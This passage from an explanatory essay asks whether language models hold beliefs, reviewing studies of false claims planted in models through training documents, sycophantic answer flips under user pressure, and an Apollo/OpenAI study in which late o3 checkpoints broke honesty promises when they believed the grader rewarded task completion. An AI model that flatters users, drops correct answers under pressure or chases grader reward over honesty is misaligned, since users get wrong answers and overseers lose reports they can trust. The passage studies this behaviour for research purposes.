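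To test whether the claim had spread to other tasks, the researchers asked the model, without mentioning the claim, to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the claim directly, by telling the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, and by having another model point out contradictions over four turns of a debate.

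Most of the false claims passed both kinds of test. The model used them in its work and often defended them in the debate with details from the documents. When a false claim appeared only in the system prompt, the model used it in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged, which looks more like acceptance for a purpose than belief. A third method, which edited particular facts inside the network, mostly failed to affect related answers.

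Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were much more fragile. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. An interpreter would hesitate to say that the model believed the law.

These results bear on the follow-through test, because one change affected many later answers that nobody had trained separately. They are harder to interpret for the evidence test. The model that kept saying cakes should be baked at 450°F was resisting good arguments for the truth, so its firmness might be stubbornness. But it had been trained on thousands of documents in favour of the higher temperature, and a person who had read as many wouldn't give way to one opponent either. The model gave up the claims that conflicted most with everything else it had learned, and those are the claims that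 a system that weighs its evidence should be most likely to drop.

### Withdrawing claims to please

Developers train chatbots on people's ratings, and people often like to hear that they are right. Chatbots certainly withdraw some claims because this pleases someone, whatever the evidence. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes reasoning models under pressure over eight turns. In models that reasoned well, the most common failure was that the written reasoning stayed with the correct option to the end but the final answer switched to a wrong one, much as a witness might withdraw true testimony under threat.

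A wish to please the user doesn't fully explain why models revise their answers. Ma and colleagues also presented their reference notes as the user's own opinion, by putting "I think" in front of them. A model that revised its answers mainly to please users should have found these versions more persuasive, but on average all four models found them less persuasive. The rate at which Qwen3-8B corrected its mistakes fell from 53.7% to 40.0%. A system that follows evidence should respond this way, because a reference note is usually more reliable than a user's opinion. A wish to please also doesn't easily explain the unprompted withdrawals that Yang and Jia recorded, since no user had objected.

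Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, varied evidence and pressure separately. In 36 scenarios, they gave a model a claim such as "The patient should receive antibiotics" and then added a relevant fact, a demand from someone with a stake in the matter, both, or neither. They scored, from −1 to 1, how consistently each addition moved the model towards the conclusion it favoured. When Qwen3-8B had to oppose the claim, support it or say it was uncertain, evidence scored 0.35 and pressure 0.12. For Llama-3.1-8B the scores were 0.20 and 0.02.

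When Qwen3-8B instead had to recommend an action, evidence scored −0.04 and pressure 0.18. This suggests that the model judged by the facts but recommended what somebody wanted, though in another run with the same scenarios, evidence outweighed pressure in its recommendations too. The scores depend heavily on how researchers sample and record the answers, so they can't establish a general rule about how the model uses its judgments.

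More capable models may also be less compliant. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), models discussed moral questions in groups of four. When everyone else in the group disagreed, the less capable models switched to the others' view 91.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% for the more capable ones. Not all of this switching was compliance, since other people's opinions can be evidence on a moral question.

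A model could also learn to please whatever scores it in training, rather than its users. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, studied this with OpenAI in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026). The researchers took versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on opposing sets of documents. One copy learned that the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs, rewarded completing tasks, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

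| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completing tasks | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

On coding tasks too, the later versions tended more to favor what the grader rewarded over what users or developers wanted. Højmark and colleagues didn't test retraction, and these versions of o3 aren't the ones OpenAI released, but the results make the rival explanation more credible. If a grader rewarded "I was wrong" whenever a user complained, a model like the late version might learn to output those words because they were rewarded. This would be hard to detect, because whenever the grader rewarded following evidence, the model would behave exactly like one that followed evidence.

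This explanation is hard to use as an argument that models have no beliefs at all. The late version of o3 changed its behaviour because of what it had learned about the grader from the documents. The natural way to describe this is that it believed the grader rewarded certain things and wanted the reward. So even if a model withdraws "Barcelona" only to please, an interpreter still has reason to credit it with beliefs about its grader or its user, though the withdrawal doesn't show what it believes about Spain.

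### Which tests current models pass

Models pass the verbal test easily, but some would pass it regardless of how they assessed the objection. They pass the evidence test only in some conditions. They do best when they can reason before answering and when good evidence clearly requires a different answer. They are less reliable when they should keep their answer, and several adjust too much or too little in response to a piece of evidence.

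The best results on the follow-through test concern plausible claims that researchers trained into a model with thousands of documents. Much less is known about corrections that a user makes in conversation. Most of the experiments stop at the model's next answer and don't give it a task that depends on the correction, such as booking a flight or writing a program.

Most of the models in these studies were also small, and several dated from 2024 or 2025. The most capable models of late 2026 reason at much greater length, and longer reasoning improved results in several of the experiments. Size alone may not help as much, since the 397-billion-parameter model weighed its coin tosses no better than models a fiftieth of its size.
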